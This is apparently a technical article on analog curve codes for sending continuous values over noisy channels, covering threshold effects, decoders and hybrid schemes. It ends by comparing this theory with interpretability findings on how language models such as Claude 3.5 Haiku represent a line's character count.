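The contribution of small errors to the mean squared error falls as exp(−2RT). The best compromise is R = C/6, where this contribution and that of anomalous errors both fall as exp(−CT/3). When R is between C/6 and C, anomalous errors are still rare but make up most of the mean squared error.

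A receiver that estimates only an unknown signal strength has no threshold effect, because the signal depends linearly on the strength. When the receiver estimates strength and arrival time together, a wrong time estimate also corrupts the strength estimate. The wrong time estimates are spread evenly over the range of possible times, while the corresponding strength estimates fall near a particular wrong value.

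### Trading accuracy against the chance of an outage

In his 2018 paper, Merhav limits the probability of anomalous errors separately instead of averaging them with the other errors. He calls an anomalous error an outage, requires its probability to be at most exp(−λN) for every source value, and asks how fast the remaining error can fall as N grows. The designer also chooses which noise vectors count as an outage.

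His upper limit on accuracy holds under these conditions:

- The source lies in a finite interval, and every signal, rather than only the average one, obeys the power limit.
- The cost of an error is symmetric and convex and, on an exponential scale, behaves like a power of the error.
- The curve may have jumps, but a large enough share of it must be continuous and of finite length.
- If a noise vector with one zero component counts as an outage, it still counts when that component becomes non-zero. The set of noise vectors that don't count shrinks to a point as the noise vanishes.

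The best outage region turns out to be everything outside a ball of radius σ√(N(1 + w)), where w solves

w − ln(1 + w) = 2λ.

Packing tubes of this radius gives a mean squared error that falls at best roughly as [(1 + w)/SNR]^N, so protecting against outages reduces accuracy as much as multiplying the noise variance by 1 + w would. Setting w = 1 is equivalent to losing 3 dB of SNR and gives λ = 0.153. For N = 100, the outage probability is then around 2×10⁻⁷, but the theorem gives only the exponential rate, so the true probability could differ by a sizeable factor.

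Merhav proves that a code can reach this limit at high SNR when w is at most 1. For larger w, the codes he constructs fall short of the limit. The code that reaches the limit is digital. It rounds the source and sends the result as a point of a high-dimensional lattice, so the theorem doesn't show that a continuous curve can do as well.

*Weak-Noise Modulation-Estimation of Vector Parameters* (Merhav, 2019) extends the analysis to several numbers sent together, requiring only that the outage probability tend to zero. The numbers share the channel's capacity, so more accuracy for one means less for the others. With d equally important numbers, each gets 1/d of the capacity, and its squared error falls roughly as (1 + SNR)^(−N/d). This trade-off arises when the designer also optimises the signals. In many fixed signal designs, such as a sum of orthogonal waveforms, the error in one number doesn't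 depend on the others.

### Coding several source numbers together

Sending numbers in blocks can remove much of the loss from Gaussian tails. The transmitter sends M source numbers over N channel uses by mapping them to an M-dimensional surface in N dimensions instead of a curve. The ratio r = N/M replaces N in OPTA. Because the length of the noise vector varies relatively little in a long block, the folds no longer need a wide margin for unusually strong noise.

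The code with five parallel line segments shows how much there is to gain. At 20 dB its SDR is 32.5 dB, while the limit for a uniform source with two channel uses per number is 41.6 dB. The difference of 9.1 dB has three sources:

- **Spacing, 4.6 dB.** The lines are 7.1σ apart. In a long block, the noise takes up the same volume as a cube of side √(2πe)σ, or 4.1σ.
- **Outline, 3.1 dB.** In many dimensions, the signal points can fill a ball instead of a square.
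- **Wrong lines, 1.4 dB.** In long blocks, anomalous errors can become negligible.

Floor and Ramstad list four conditions under which a surface could reach OPTA for a Gaussian source as M and N grow with r fixed. Lengths here are divided by √N.

1. The surface is nearly flat within a distance σ of every point.
2. It stretches the source equally in every direction and at every point. This is sufficient but not necessary.
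3. Different folds are more than 2σ√(1 − 1/r) apart, and the tube around the surface doesn't intersect itself.
4. The surface fills the channel space as densely as the first and third conditions and the power limit allow.

Under these conditions the anomalous error tends to zero, and a volume calculation like the one for curves gives the OPTA error. But Floor and Ramstad say only that a mapping can "potentially" reach this error, because they don't prove that such surfaces exist. The abstract of the 2024 journal version also says that they do not offer a complete framework.

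The third and fourth conditions also conflict with each other. The volume calculation assumes that the tubes can fill nearly all of the space. For parallel flat pieces, a slice across the tubes is a packing of balls, and known bounds show that the fraction of space non-overlapping balls can fill shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. With r = 2, this would leave such a mapping at least 3.6 dB below OPTA. Good digital codes avoid the loss by letting the balls overlap where the noise seldom reaches. A proof for surfaces would probably have to relax the third condition in the same way.

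Running several curves side by side is not enough either. Floor and Ramstad prove that the SDR of such a combination eventually grows only as fast as that of its worst part. Suppose two numbers share three channel uses, with one sent uncoded on a single use and the other on a curve through the remaining two. The first number's error falls only as 1/SNR, so the SDR of the pair grows as SNR rather than SNR^1.5.

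Longer blocks also add delay and make decoding harder, and short ones may gain little. *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime* (2012) calculates the penalty for a finite block using the probability that the error exceeds a chosen level. The penalty per channel use shrinks as one over the square root of the block length, so making a block four times as long halves it. In some cases, the best known strategy for short blocks is to send each source symbol separately, even though coding over long enough blocks would do better.

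## Decoding the signal and softening the failure

Once the curve is fixed, a better receiver can still reduce the error caused by choosing the wrong fold. Changing what the transmitter sends can make the failure gentler, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat at the design SNR.

### Picking one fold or averaging over several

The nearest-point decoder is also called the maximum-likelihood (ML) decoder. The minimum-mean-squared-error (MMSE) decoder instead averages all source values, weighting each by its plausibility given the received signal y:

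x̂(y) = ∫ x p(x) exp(−‖y − S(x)‖²/2σ²) dx / ∫ p(x) exp(−‖y − S(x)‖²/2σ²) dx.

The two decoders differ most when y falls between folds. On the a = 8 curve, the points for x = 0 and x = 0.123 lie on neighbouring folds, 0.538 apart. Suppose σ = 0.1 and the received point is halfway between them, at (0.607, 0.247, 0.705, −0.035). Both folds are 0.269 away, and every other fold is at least 0.75 away.

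The ML decoder outputs either 0 or 0.123. Either choice is wrong half the time, so the expected squared error is 0.0076. The MMSE decoder outputs 0.0615, which is always off by 0.0615, so its expected squared error is half as large, 0.0038. But 0.0615 is almost certainly not the value sent. If it had been, the fast hand would have pointed the opposite way, and the signal point would have been 1.41 from the received one, which is 14 standard deviations of the noise.

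The decoders' estimates differ only in a narrow strip. If the received point is half a standard deviation closer to the first fold, that fold gets 94% of the weight and the MMSE estimate is 0.008. At one standard deviation, the weight is 99.5%. In an approximation that treats each pair of neighbouring folds as two isolated points, the MMSE decoder reduces the anomalous error at σ = 0.1 by about a quarter and raises the SDR by about 1 dB, so it softens the threshold without moving it far.

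MMSE decoding also limits the error in very strong noise, where its estimate approaches the source's mean and its mean squared error never exceeds the source variance. An ML decoder still outputs whichever value best fits the received signal, however noisy that signal is. For a source on an interval, guessing a value at random from the source's distribution gives twice the mean squared error of always guessing the mean.

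The MMSE decoder's better average performance requires more computation. It also requires the source's distribution and the value of σ, which the ML decoder doesn't need. If the value used for σ is too low, the MMSE decoder behaves like the ML decoder, and if the value is too high, it blends folds that it could have distinguished. Floor and Ramstad base their theory on ML decoding because the MMSE decoder is hard to analyse, and they accept a loss at low SNR.

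Akyol and colleagues computed the integrals numerically on a uniform grid. When they sent two source numbers in one channel use along a spiral, changing only the decoder from ML to MMSE improved the SDR significantly. In *Low-Complexity Near-Optimal Decoding for Analog Joint Source Channel Coding* (2013), Fresnedo, Vazquez-Araujo and colleagues propose a two-step decoder that comes close to MMSE performance with less computation.

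A system judged by mean squared error should average the two candidates, but one that acts on the value may do better with both candidates and their probabilities. An action suited to the average, 0.0615, may be wrong for both 0 and 0.123.

### Ruling out folds with other information

Prior knowledge can break the tie between folds. If the source value at fold A is more probable than the one at fold B, the decoder should move the boundary between them towards B by

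(σ²/d) ln(p_A/p_B).

With σ = 0.1, d = 0.538 and A nine times as probable, the boundary moves by 0.041. The overall chance of confusing these two folds falls from 0.36% to 0.20%, but the decoder now assigns B's value to the wrong fold 1.1% of the time, about three times as often as before.

A firm limit on the source is more effective. Suppose x is a temperature that can change by at most 0.05 between readings, and the receiver knows the previous value, so it needs to search only a range of width 0.1. The nearest wrong folds correspond to temperatures 0.123 away from the true value, so they always fall outside that range.

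A second measurement can be useful even if it is much less accurate than the curve. Let its error be Gaussian with standard deviation τ and independent of the channel noise. The measurement acts as an extra coordinate, and the chance of preferring a fold whose source value differs by J becomes

P = Q(½ √(d²/σ² + J²/τ²)).

With σ = 0.1, the a = 8 curve has a typical small error of 0.0028. A second sensor with τ = 0.03 is about eleven times less precise, so it hardly changes the small errors. But it cuts the chance of a jump to a given neighbouring fold from 0.0036 to 0.00036, and reduces the total mean squared error by a factor of six. The transmitter needs no information about the second sensor.

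If no second sensor is available, the transmitter can send the coarse information itself.

### A coarse digital part with an analog remainder

Hybrid digital-analog coding rounds the source, sends the rounded value with an error-correcting code, and sends the rounding error in analog form. The receiver decodes the rounded value and adds its estimate of the rounding error. In *Hybrid digital-analog (HDA) joint source-channel codes for broadcasting and robust communications*, Mittal and Phamdo (2002) constructed codes of this kind that reach the Shannon limit at the design SNR and have a less severe threshold than purely digital codes.

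An idealised calculation shows the benefit. Use N − 1 of the N channel uses for a perfect digital code built for SNR₀, and the last one for the remainder. For a Gaussian source and unlimited block length, the SDR at any SNR from SNR₀ upwards is

SDR = (1 + SNR₀)^(N−1) (1 + SNR).

With N = 3 this gives:

| Actual SNR | Hybrid built for 10 dB | Hybrid built for 15 dB | OPTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 31.2 dB | digital part fails | 31.2 dB |
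| 15 dB | 36.0 dB | 45.4 dB | 45.4 dB |
| 20 dB | 40.9 dB | 50.3 dB | 60.1 dB |
| 25 dB | 45.8 dB | 55.3 dB | 75.0 dB |

A purely digital system built for an SNR of 15 dB would stay at an SDR of 45.4 dB on every better channel. The hybrid gains 10 dB of SDR for each additional 10 dB of SNR and loses nothing at its design SNR. Lowering the design SNR from 15 to 10 dB keeps the link working on worse channels but reduces SDR by over 9 dB on all the better ones.

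Real hybrids use a coarser quantiser than a purely digital system would, to make room for the remainder, as RWTH Aachen's *Hybrid Digital-Analog Coding* explains. If the two parts share the same channel uses, they also share power. Wang and colleagues derive the ideal SDR for a system with half a channel use per source number, and find that any power given to the analog part reduces accuracy at the design SNR. By their formulas, giving the analog part 5% of the power lowers the SDR by only 0.09 dB at a design SNR of 10 dB, and raises it by 2 dB if the actual SNR is 30 dB.

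Skoglund, Phamdo and Alajaji (2002), in *Design and Performance of VQ-Based Hybrid Digital–Analog Joint Source–Channel Codes*, built a simple version for short blocks. It represents eight source numbers by one 8-bit index, sends the bits separately over eight channel uses, and sends the eight remainders over another eight. The best decoder would average over the digital and analog readings together, but this would require computing integrals numerically for every received signal. Their decoder instead handles the two parts separately and adds the results.

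In simulations, this hybrid system did better than two digital systems and plain repetition at SNRs of 9 dB and above. At low SNRs, repetition and the digital system with a strong error-correcting code did better than the hybrid. That digital system had a delay of 1,024 samples and needed about 3,800 operations per sample to decode, while the hybrid had a delay of eight samples and needed one operation per sample.

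A hybrid system can also send its analog remainder through a curve mapping. Skoglund, Phamdo and Alajaji (2006), in *Hybrid Digital–Analog Source–Channel Coding for Bandwidth Compression/Expansion*, tested this with two channel uses per number, a strong error-correcting code and 30% of the power in the analog part. Successive source numbers had a correlation of 0.8. At an SNR of 20 dB, repeating the remainder twice gave an SDR of 28 dB, and a trained nonlinear mapping gave about 33 dB. The limit for this source is 44.5 dB. Unlike repetition, the nonlinear mapping has to be designed for an assumed SNR. Its advantage at 20 dB fell from 5 dB to 3 dB when the assumed SNR was 15 dB, and to 1 dB when it was 25 dB.

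With short blocks, the gap between even the best hybrid and the limit grows steadily. Taherzadeh and Khandani prove that any hybrid that sends one number at a time and decodes its two parts separately has the same logarithmic loss as evenly spaced segments, even if the designer retunes the code for every SNR.

### Spreading the digits over the channel uses

A single hybrid gains only 10 dB of SDR per 10 dB of SNR above its threshold. To do better with one fixed code, Taherzadeh and Khandani abandon smooth curves, which takes their codes outside Ziv's limit. Their first scheme assigns the binary digits of x to the coordinates in turn, and each coordinate reads its own digits in a base α greater than 2:

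s₁ = b₁/α + b_(N+1)/α² + b_(2N+1)/α³ + …

The larger base leaves gaps. In ordinary binary, 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so the slightest noise can change every digit. In base α, two values that first differ in digit k are at least α^(−k)(α − 2)/(α − 1) apart. Noise of size σ therefore leaves about log(1/σ)/log α digits of each coordinate readable. As the noise falls, more digits become readable on all N coordinates at once, and the SDR grows roughly as SNR^β with

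β = N log 2 / log α.

For N = 4, β is 2 when α = 4 and 2.52 when α = 3. In the paper's simulations, SDR kept growing faster for both codes than for an older code made of parallel segments, which settled at an exponent of 1.

The gaps use up power and space. With α = 4 and N = 4, the estimated SDR at an SNR of 20 dB is limited to about 36 dB, mostly by errors in the second digit of each coordinate. The a = 8 curve reaches 46.3 dB with the same four channel uses. Reducing σ by a factor of four makes one more digit readable on each coordinate, so every 12 dB of SNR adds 24 dB to the digit code's SDR but 12 dB to the curve's. The digit code overtakes the curve at an SNR of about 30 dB. A smaller α gives a steeper slope but worse results at low SNR.

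No fixed α above 2 gives the full exponent N. Taherzadeh and Khandani's second scheme achieves it by returning to binary and sending the digits in groups, each one digit longer than the last, with a zero after each group as a guard. Since the groups keep growing, the guards take up a shrinking share of the digits. The proved error is at most

D ≤ c₁ σ^(2N) 2^(c₂ √(log₂ 1/σ)),

where c₁ and c₂ depend only on N. The gap to OPTA, in decibels, grows at most as the square root of the SNR in decibels. In simulations with N = 4, the slope was close to 4 but fluctuated, because errors in different groups dominated at different SNRs.

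They also combine this scheme with a code tuned to one noise level. The combined code stays within a fixed number of decibels of OPTA at that level and keeps the exponent N as the noise falls further. Reznic, Feder and Zamir showed that a system optimal at one noise level can improve only as fast as the SNR when the noise falls below that level. Their result doesn't apply to the combined code because it never quite reaches the optimum.

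In *Few-Shot Channel-Agnostic Analog Coding*, Maddah-Ali and Mohajer reduce the growth of the gap further by giving later digits a larger base. Their transmitter doesn't need to know the SNR, and for large SNR they prove

log SDR ≥ N log SNR − 10N log log SNR,

apart from terms that grow more slowly. The gap in decibels now grows only as the logarithm of the SNR in decibels.

That guarantee is weak at ordinary SNRs. For N = 3, an intermediate bound in the proof guarantees an SDR of only 66 dB at an SNR of 59 dB, where repetition gives 64 dB and OPTA is 177 dB. Below 59 dB, repetition has the better guarantee. The code probably does much better than its bound, which leaves out any information in partly corrupted digits.

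### Refining an estimate without knowing the noise

Digit codes refine the estimate of x with each later digit. Reznic, Feder and Zamir instead refine it in analog layers, using the receiver's earlier estimate to choose the fold.

Suppose the receiver has a rough estimate of 0.36 for a single number, x = 0.374. The next layer sends the fractional part of 10x, which is 0.74. This is consistent with x = 0.074, 0.174, 0.274, 0.374 and so on, and the receiver chooses 0.374 because it is closest to the rough estimate. An error of 0.02 in the fractional part becomes an error of only 0.002 in x. If the rough estimate is off by more than about 0.05, the receiver picks the wrong fold.

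Digital refinements serve the same purpose, but a digit can't become more accurate once it is received correctly. Using the fractional part instead lets every layer improve with the channel. The full scheme replaces the whole numbers with a high-dimensional lattice, which reduces the spacing that long blocks need.

With one channel use per source number, this method can work at all SNRs above a minimum SNR₀ with almost no loss. *Joint Wyner-Ziv/Dirty Paper coding by modulo-lattice modulation* (2008) shows that, for long blocks, one encoder can achieve at least (SNR₀ − 1)/(SNR₀ + 1) times the best SDR at each of these SNRs. With SNR₀ at 20 dB, the loss is at most 0.09 dB. A better channel can't cause a wrong fold because it only reduces the effective noise.

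With more bandwidth, robustness becomes expensive. Lev and Khina, in *Universal Joint Source-Channel Coding Under an Input Energy Constraint*, study a channel with unlimited bandwidth but limited energy E per source number. They require the error to satisfy

D ≤ σₓ² / (1 + (Ẽ/N₀)²)

at every noise level N₀ above an arbitrarily small minimum, where Ẽ is a reference energy that the designer chooses. Their transmitter sends the source uncoded in the first layer, then adds layers designed for successively weaker noise. The receiver uses only as many layers as the actual noise allows. In stronger noise it falls back on a coarser estimate instead of choosing wrong folds.

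The best earlier scheme needed E = 2.32Ẽ. Lev and Khina prove that 2.167Ẽ is enough with purely linear layers, and 1.961Ẽ if the last layer uses pulse-position modulation. No scheme can succeed with less than 0.906Ẽ, so up to 3.4 dB of energy might still be saved. These proofs assume long blocks. In their simulations, two layers were enough, with a total energy of about 1.6Ẽ for long blocks and about 1.25Ẽ for a single uniformly distributed source number.

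If N₀ equals Ẽ, the scheme with energy 1.961Ẽ guarantees an SDR of 3 dB, while an ideal system that knew the noise level in advance could reach 17 dB with the same energy. The difference is much larger at weaker noise, because the ideal SDR grows exponentially with E/N₀. Lev and Khina cite a proof by Köken and Tuncel that no scheme with finite energy can maintain exponential improvement at every noise level.

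### Checking a finished design

Four checks catch most of the faults described so far:

1. Plot the self-distance for source values across the whole range. At the design noise level, the lowest dip after the first rise should be about 8 to 9 standard deviations high. A much lower dip means frequent wrong folds, and a much higher one means the curve could be longer.
2. Sweep the SNR while keeping the transmitter fixed and giving the receiver the true noise level, as Skoglund and colleagues did. Plot the SDR beside repetition and OPTA, in steps of 1 dB or less. The a = 8 curve loses 11 dB of SDR between SNRs of 16.5 and 14.0 dB, and a coarse sweep would hide where the fall begins.
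3. Draw a histogram of the errors with a logarithmic vertical axis. With ML decoding, wrong folds appear as separate peaks, at ±0.123 for a = 8. With MMSE decoding, some errors fall between the peaks. At σ = 0.1, a run of 10,000 transmissions contains about 72 wrong folds, but at the threshold it contains only about three. At σ = 0.05 the rate is one in 13 million, so the engineer should calculate it from the self-distance instead.
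4. Plot the average error and the mean squared error against x, up to both ends of the source range. On a closed curve that carries an interval, small noise at the ends can turn the lowest value into the highest. An open curve avoids this but still has biased estimates at its ends. For a uniform source in weak noise, the ML estimate at an end is too far inwards by 0.4 of the usual typical error, on average, and the MMSE estimate by 0.9.

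## Treating a language model's character count as a curve code

Many documents, from emails to court rulings, wrap their text at a fixed line width. To predict the line breaks in such a document, a language model needs to track how many characters are in the current line. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count along a curve, which shares many properties with a Shannon–Kotelnikov mapping.

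A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the input includes neither the tokens' lengths nor a running character count. For each token the model carries a long vector, the residual stream, which its layers read from and add to. To place a line break, the layers have to add up the token lengths since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and subtract the count from the width. They then have to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

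### The shape of the count curve

Gurnee and colleagues stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. The researchers then averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, which gave one vector for each count from 1 to 150.

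Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance of the 150 averages. The averages trace the rippled count curve, which looks something like a helix in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the next three.

A second method gave a similar result. It writes each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at any time. Ten of these features track the character count, each active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. For most counts, two are active together. The sum of the ten features closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks.

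Two interventions showed that the model uses the curve. Deleting the six directions from an early layer substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also took a 42-character line, subtracted the average vector for its true count and added the average for a different count, which changed whether Haiku broke the line.

To measure how precisely the vectors specify the count, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict it from the residual stream. After layer 1, the probes had a root mean squared error of 5 characters.

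The cosine similarity between two count vectors is close to 1 for neighbouring counts, falls below zero as the counts move apart, then becomes positive again. This ringing appears because a few dimensions can hold only the lowest-frequency components of a sharply peaked similarity pattern. From layer 0 to layer 3, the central peak becomes narrower and the outer peaks become higher.

### Why the count isn't on a straight line

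Gurnee and colleagues attribute the curve to the need to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. If the model stored the count as a distance along one direction, with a fixed gap between neighbouring counts, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Very long vectors cause trouble in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

Transformers also rescale vectors to a standard length before using them, which in effect places the points on a sphere. A straight line projected onto a sphere of radius 1 covers at most half a great circle, an arc of length π, so neighbouring counts would be at most 0.021 apart on average. The a = 8 curve with two rotating hands lies on a sphere of the same radius and is 35.8 long, so neighbouring counts would be 0.24 apart on average.

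The opposite extreme is to give every count its own direction. This would separate the counts well, but it would take 150 dimensions that the model also uses for other information. The rippled curve is a compromise between the two extremes.

The researchers also simulated the compromise. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with ringing. With more points and a relatively narrower zone of attraction, the bending becomes extreme, "approaching a space-filling curve in the limit", as does Shannon's line through a square.

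But the simulation has a different objective from a curve code. A designer who wants a low squared error spreads neighbouring values as far apart as the folds allow, whereas neighbours in the simulation attract each other. When Gurnee and colleagues call rippled curves optimal, they mean that the curves best reproduce a chosen pattern of similarities in a few dimensions. They don't calculate the error at a given noise level.

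A curve also makes it easy to compare two counts. If every hand of a rotating-hands curve turns through a suitable fixed angle, every point slides the same distance along the curve:

S(x + ε) = R(ε) S(x),

where R(ε) is a rotation matrix. All the curves that Vaishampayan and Costa generated from a linear equation have this property, but most tightly bent curves don't. Haiku's curve has it approximately. Sines and cosines account for at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. In the model, this structure lets a single matrix add a constant to any count.

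### How the parts correspond

| Curve code | Counterpart in Haiku | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Source x | Characters since the last line break | Takes whole numbers only |
| Signal curve S(x) | Average vector for each count | Training produces it, with no explicit design |
| Channel dimension N | About six directions | Using more would leave less room for other information |
| Power limit | Rescaling to a standard length | Applies to the whole vector, not just the count |
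| Noise | Other information that overlaps the six directions | Neither random nor equal in every direction |
| Decoder | Attention heads and later layers | Never has to output the count itself |
| Mean squared error | Wrongly placed line breaks | Some large misreadings do no harm |

The first four rows match well. The theory of stretch may also explain why the ten features cover wider ranges at higher counts. Small counts are more common because they occur in every line, including the short lines that never reach large counts. If the test text had the same number of lines at each width, counts near 10 would be about nine times as common as counts near 140, and the cube-root rule would give the counts near 10 about twice the stretch. Gurnee and colleagues compare the widening to animals' perception of number, which also becomes coarser for larger quantities. Errors that build up along the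 line could also cause the widening.

The last row matters when judging an error. If the line width is 150, mistaking a count of 30 for 70 changes nothing because there is plenty of room either way, but mistaking 145 for 105 makes the model miss the line break. The squared error is the same for both mistakes.

### What counts as noise inside a model

A model always produces the same vector from the same text, so it has no channel noise. Two tokens with a count of 42 still have different residual streams because they differ in meaning, grammar and position, and some of this information overlaps the six count directions. Across many texts, this overlap scatters the vectors around the curve much as noise would, but the scatter need not be Gaussian or equally strong in every direction.

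Later layers also respond more strongly to some disturbances than to others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed the residual streams of six models in chosen directions at an early layer and measured the change near the output. Small pushes had little effect. A push along one meaningful direction, such as gender or wealth, had a substantial effect at a smaller size than a push split between two such directions. The formula Q(d/2σ) can't describe this behaviour because it assumes that only the distance to the halfway plane matters.

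If later layers actively removed disturbances, there would be fewer wrong folds. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for such correction in four models. They took circles of artificial vectors, each circle containing a vector from real text, and measured where blocks of layers squeezed or stretched them. Vectors from real text lay in squeezed regions, or basins, separated by stretched barriers. As artificial vectors passed through more layers, they moved towards the regions occupied by vectors from real text.

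Suppose the layers treated the count curve in the same way. Each layer would pull a displaced vector back towards the curve, as a repeater on a digital line cleans up the signal before passing it on. Noise perpendicular to the curve would no longer accumulate from layer to layer, so fewer vectors would reach the halfway plane. Any vector that crossed it would be pulled to the wrong fold, making the error permanent. Displacement along the curve would remain, because every point there represents a valid count.

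Finlayson and colleagues didn't test count curves. They expect the situation to be more complicated for very similar vectors, which may share a low-dimensional surface, and the vectors for neighbouring counts are very similar.

### Errors made before the curve

In a curve code, the transmitter is given x exactly, but Haiku has to compute the character count and can get it wrong before any noise affects the result.

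The model counts characters using attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, weighting each earlier token by a relevance score. Several heads in the first layer each roughly estimate the count from the number of tokens since the line break, using an average token length of about four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each head covers a different range, and its output lies almost along a ray in the first three principal components. The outputs form the curve only when they are added together.

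The combined estimate from five heads in the first layer explains 93% of the variance in the true count, and the estimate from eleven heads in the first two layers explains 97%. Certain code symbols in the text can disturb the count at this stage.

Changing the curve can't correct these counting mistakes. If a line has 80 characters and the heads compute 76, the vector lands on the point for 76. A longer curve moves that point further from the one for 80, but the decoded value is still wrong by 4. The probe error of 5 characters therefore combines miscounting with scatter around the curve, so it isn't a measurement of σ.

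Another measurement suggests that miscounting causes a large part of the error. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates, explained 98.5% of the variance in the count after layer 1. If each line width supplied the same amount of text, this would correspond to a typical error of about 4 characters. The probe with 150 outputs, which can follow the bends of the curve, did no better. On a tightly folded curve, a linear decoder would do much worse than one that follows the bends. Either Haiku's curve is only loosely folded, or most of the error arose before the count was mapped onto the curve. The linear probe could also have used information outside the six directions.

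### How much confusion ringing causes

For two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, the distance between them is

d = √(2 − 2c).

A band of positive cosines away from the diagonal is therefore a dip in the self-distance, which marks a fold. On the a = 8 curve, the nearest fold is 0.538 away, a cosine of 0.86. Gurnee and colleagues describe the side bands of Haiku's probes as faint, so Haiku's folds are probably much further apart relative to the size of the vectors.

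The table gives the chance of mistaking one vector for another, Q(d/2σ), at σ = 0.25. The noise level and cosines are illustrative values, not measurements of Haiku.

| Pair of counts | Cosine | Distance | Chance of confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close neighbours | 0.95 | 0.32 | 26% |
| Side band | 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 1.41 | 0.2% |
| Trough between the bands | −0.3 | 1.61 | 0.06% |

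Ringing makes counts in the side band about four times as likely to be confused as counts whose vectors are at right angles, and counts in the trough about a quarter as likely. Close neighbours are still by far the easiest to confuse.

The effect on squared error is different. If the close neighbour is 6 counts away and the side band is 60, a jump to the side band adds 100 times as much squared error as a slip to the neighbour. Weighted by the chances in the table, the side band contributes 32 and the neighbour 9.5. Without ringing, the distant count would contribute only 8.4.

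The measured probe error limits how often such jumps can happen. A root mean squared error of 5 means an average squared error of 25, while one jump of 60 counts has a squared error of 3,600. Jumps that large could therefore affect at most 0.7% of tokens, even if the probes made no other mistakes. The illustrative side band would produce more jumps than that, so in Haiku either the scatter is smaller than σ = 0.25 or the side bands are fainter than 0.3.

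The model's own decoder further reduces the effect of ringing. Gurnee and colleagues describe the count, from a researcher's point of view, as the point on the curve nearest to the vector's projection, so finding it is nearest-point decoding. An attention head instead takes the inner product of a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, then applies a softmax, which exponentiates these scores and scales them to add up to 1.

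Attention exponentiates its scores, which widens the gap between a match and a side band. Suppose the score is ten times the cosine and 300 other tokens score zero. An exact match would then get 98.7% of the attention, a side band with a cosine of 0.3 would get 6.3%, and an unrelated vector would get 0.3%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Gurnee and colleagues consider the model robust to ringing. The head also compares the current count only with the tokens in the text, not with all 150 possible values, much as a receiver searches only part of the curve when the source has a firm limit.

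### Boundary heads and the clearest ambiguity

Haiku stores the width of each earlier line on the line-break token that ends it, using another curve of the same kind. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two curves. Each head's query and key matrices rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the attention score highest when the line is nearly full. Because the rotation shifts every count by about the same amount, one head works for all line widths.

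A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space. In the clearest case the researchers report, a head responds almost identically when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. As the remaining space shrinks, the head's output moves along a nearly straight line and then turns back, so it passes some positions twice. Even without noise, no decoder could resolve this ambiguity from that head's output alone. The neuron in the example from Azeglio and colleagues, whose response rises and then falls, has the same problem.

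Haiku resolves the ambiguity by adding the outputs of several heads with different offsets, usually about three in a layer.

| Head | Where its output changes most (characters remaining) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

The heads' outputs sum to a curve in two dimensions with evenly spaced values. Two principal components account for 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining, and replacing the part of the vector that lies in this plane changes whether Haiku breaks the line. The slow hand of the two-handed curve does a similar job when it selects among the eight positions that the fast hand allows. But the heads' outputs add together in the same plane, while each hand has its own two coordinates.

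The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word. Haiku represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. It scored a true line break higher than another position in 91% of random pairs. Some of the remaining errors come from Haiku's prediction of the next word.

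### The same curve in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers looked for the curve in models they could download. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested five model families. The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting line breaks, the share of the character count's variance that a linear probe explained at the best layer, and the share of the curve's variance that the first three principal components captured.

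| Model | Line breaks predicted | Linear probe | First three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 87% | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 72% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 85% | 95.3% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% | 36% | 78.8% |

The accuracy given for GPT-2 is the range over its four sizes. The largest has more parameters than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer line breaks, so size alone doesn't produce the skill. T-Tech suggests that the amount of wrapped text in the training data matters more.

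The open models' curves are simpler than Haiku's. Three components are usually enough to describe them, and the best layer for reading the count comes later than in Haiku, between layers 3 and 18. In the strongest models, the curve makes about one turn over the 150-character line.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) finds the same structure in Llama-3.1-8B. Two components rotate as the count increases, while a third rises almost steadily. The paper's idealised version is a helix of radius 1 that rises by 1 per turn.

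Such a helix, with one turn every 155 characters, hardly folds. Neighbouring counts are 0.041 apart. The points for 1 and 150 are 6.1 apart along the curve but 0.99 apart in a straight line, and only counts near opposite ends of a line of text are so much closer in a straight line than along the curve. A jump between folds would therefore confuse a nearly empty line with a nearly full one, much as the two ends of an interval can be confused when it is mapped onto a closed curve. Such a jump would need far stronger noise than an error between neighbouring counts, because it covers 24 times the distance.

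Todd and colleagues also tested whether a cleaner curve improves line breaks. Llama-3.1-8B missed the correct position by an average of 13.5 characters over line widths up to 300. They trained a small set of extra weights to move the count vectors towards the ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

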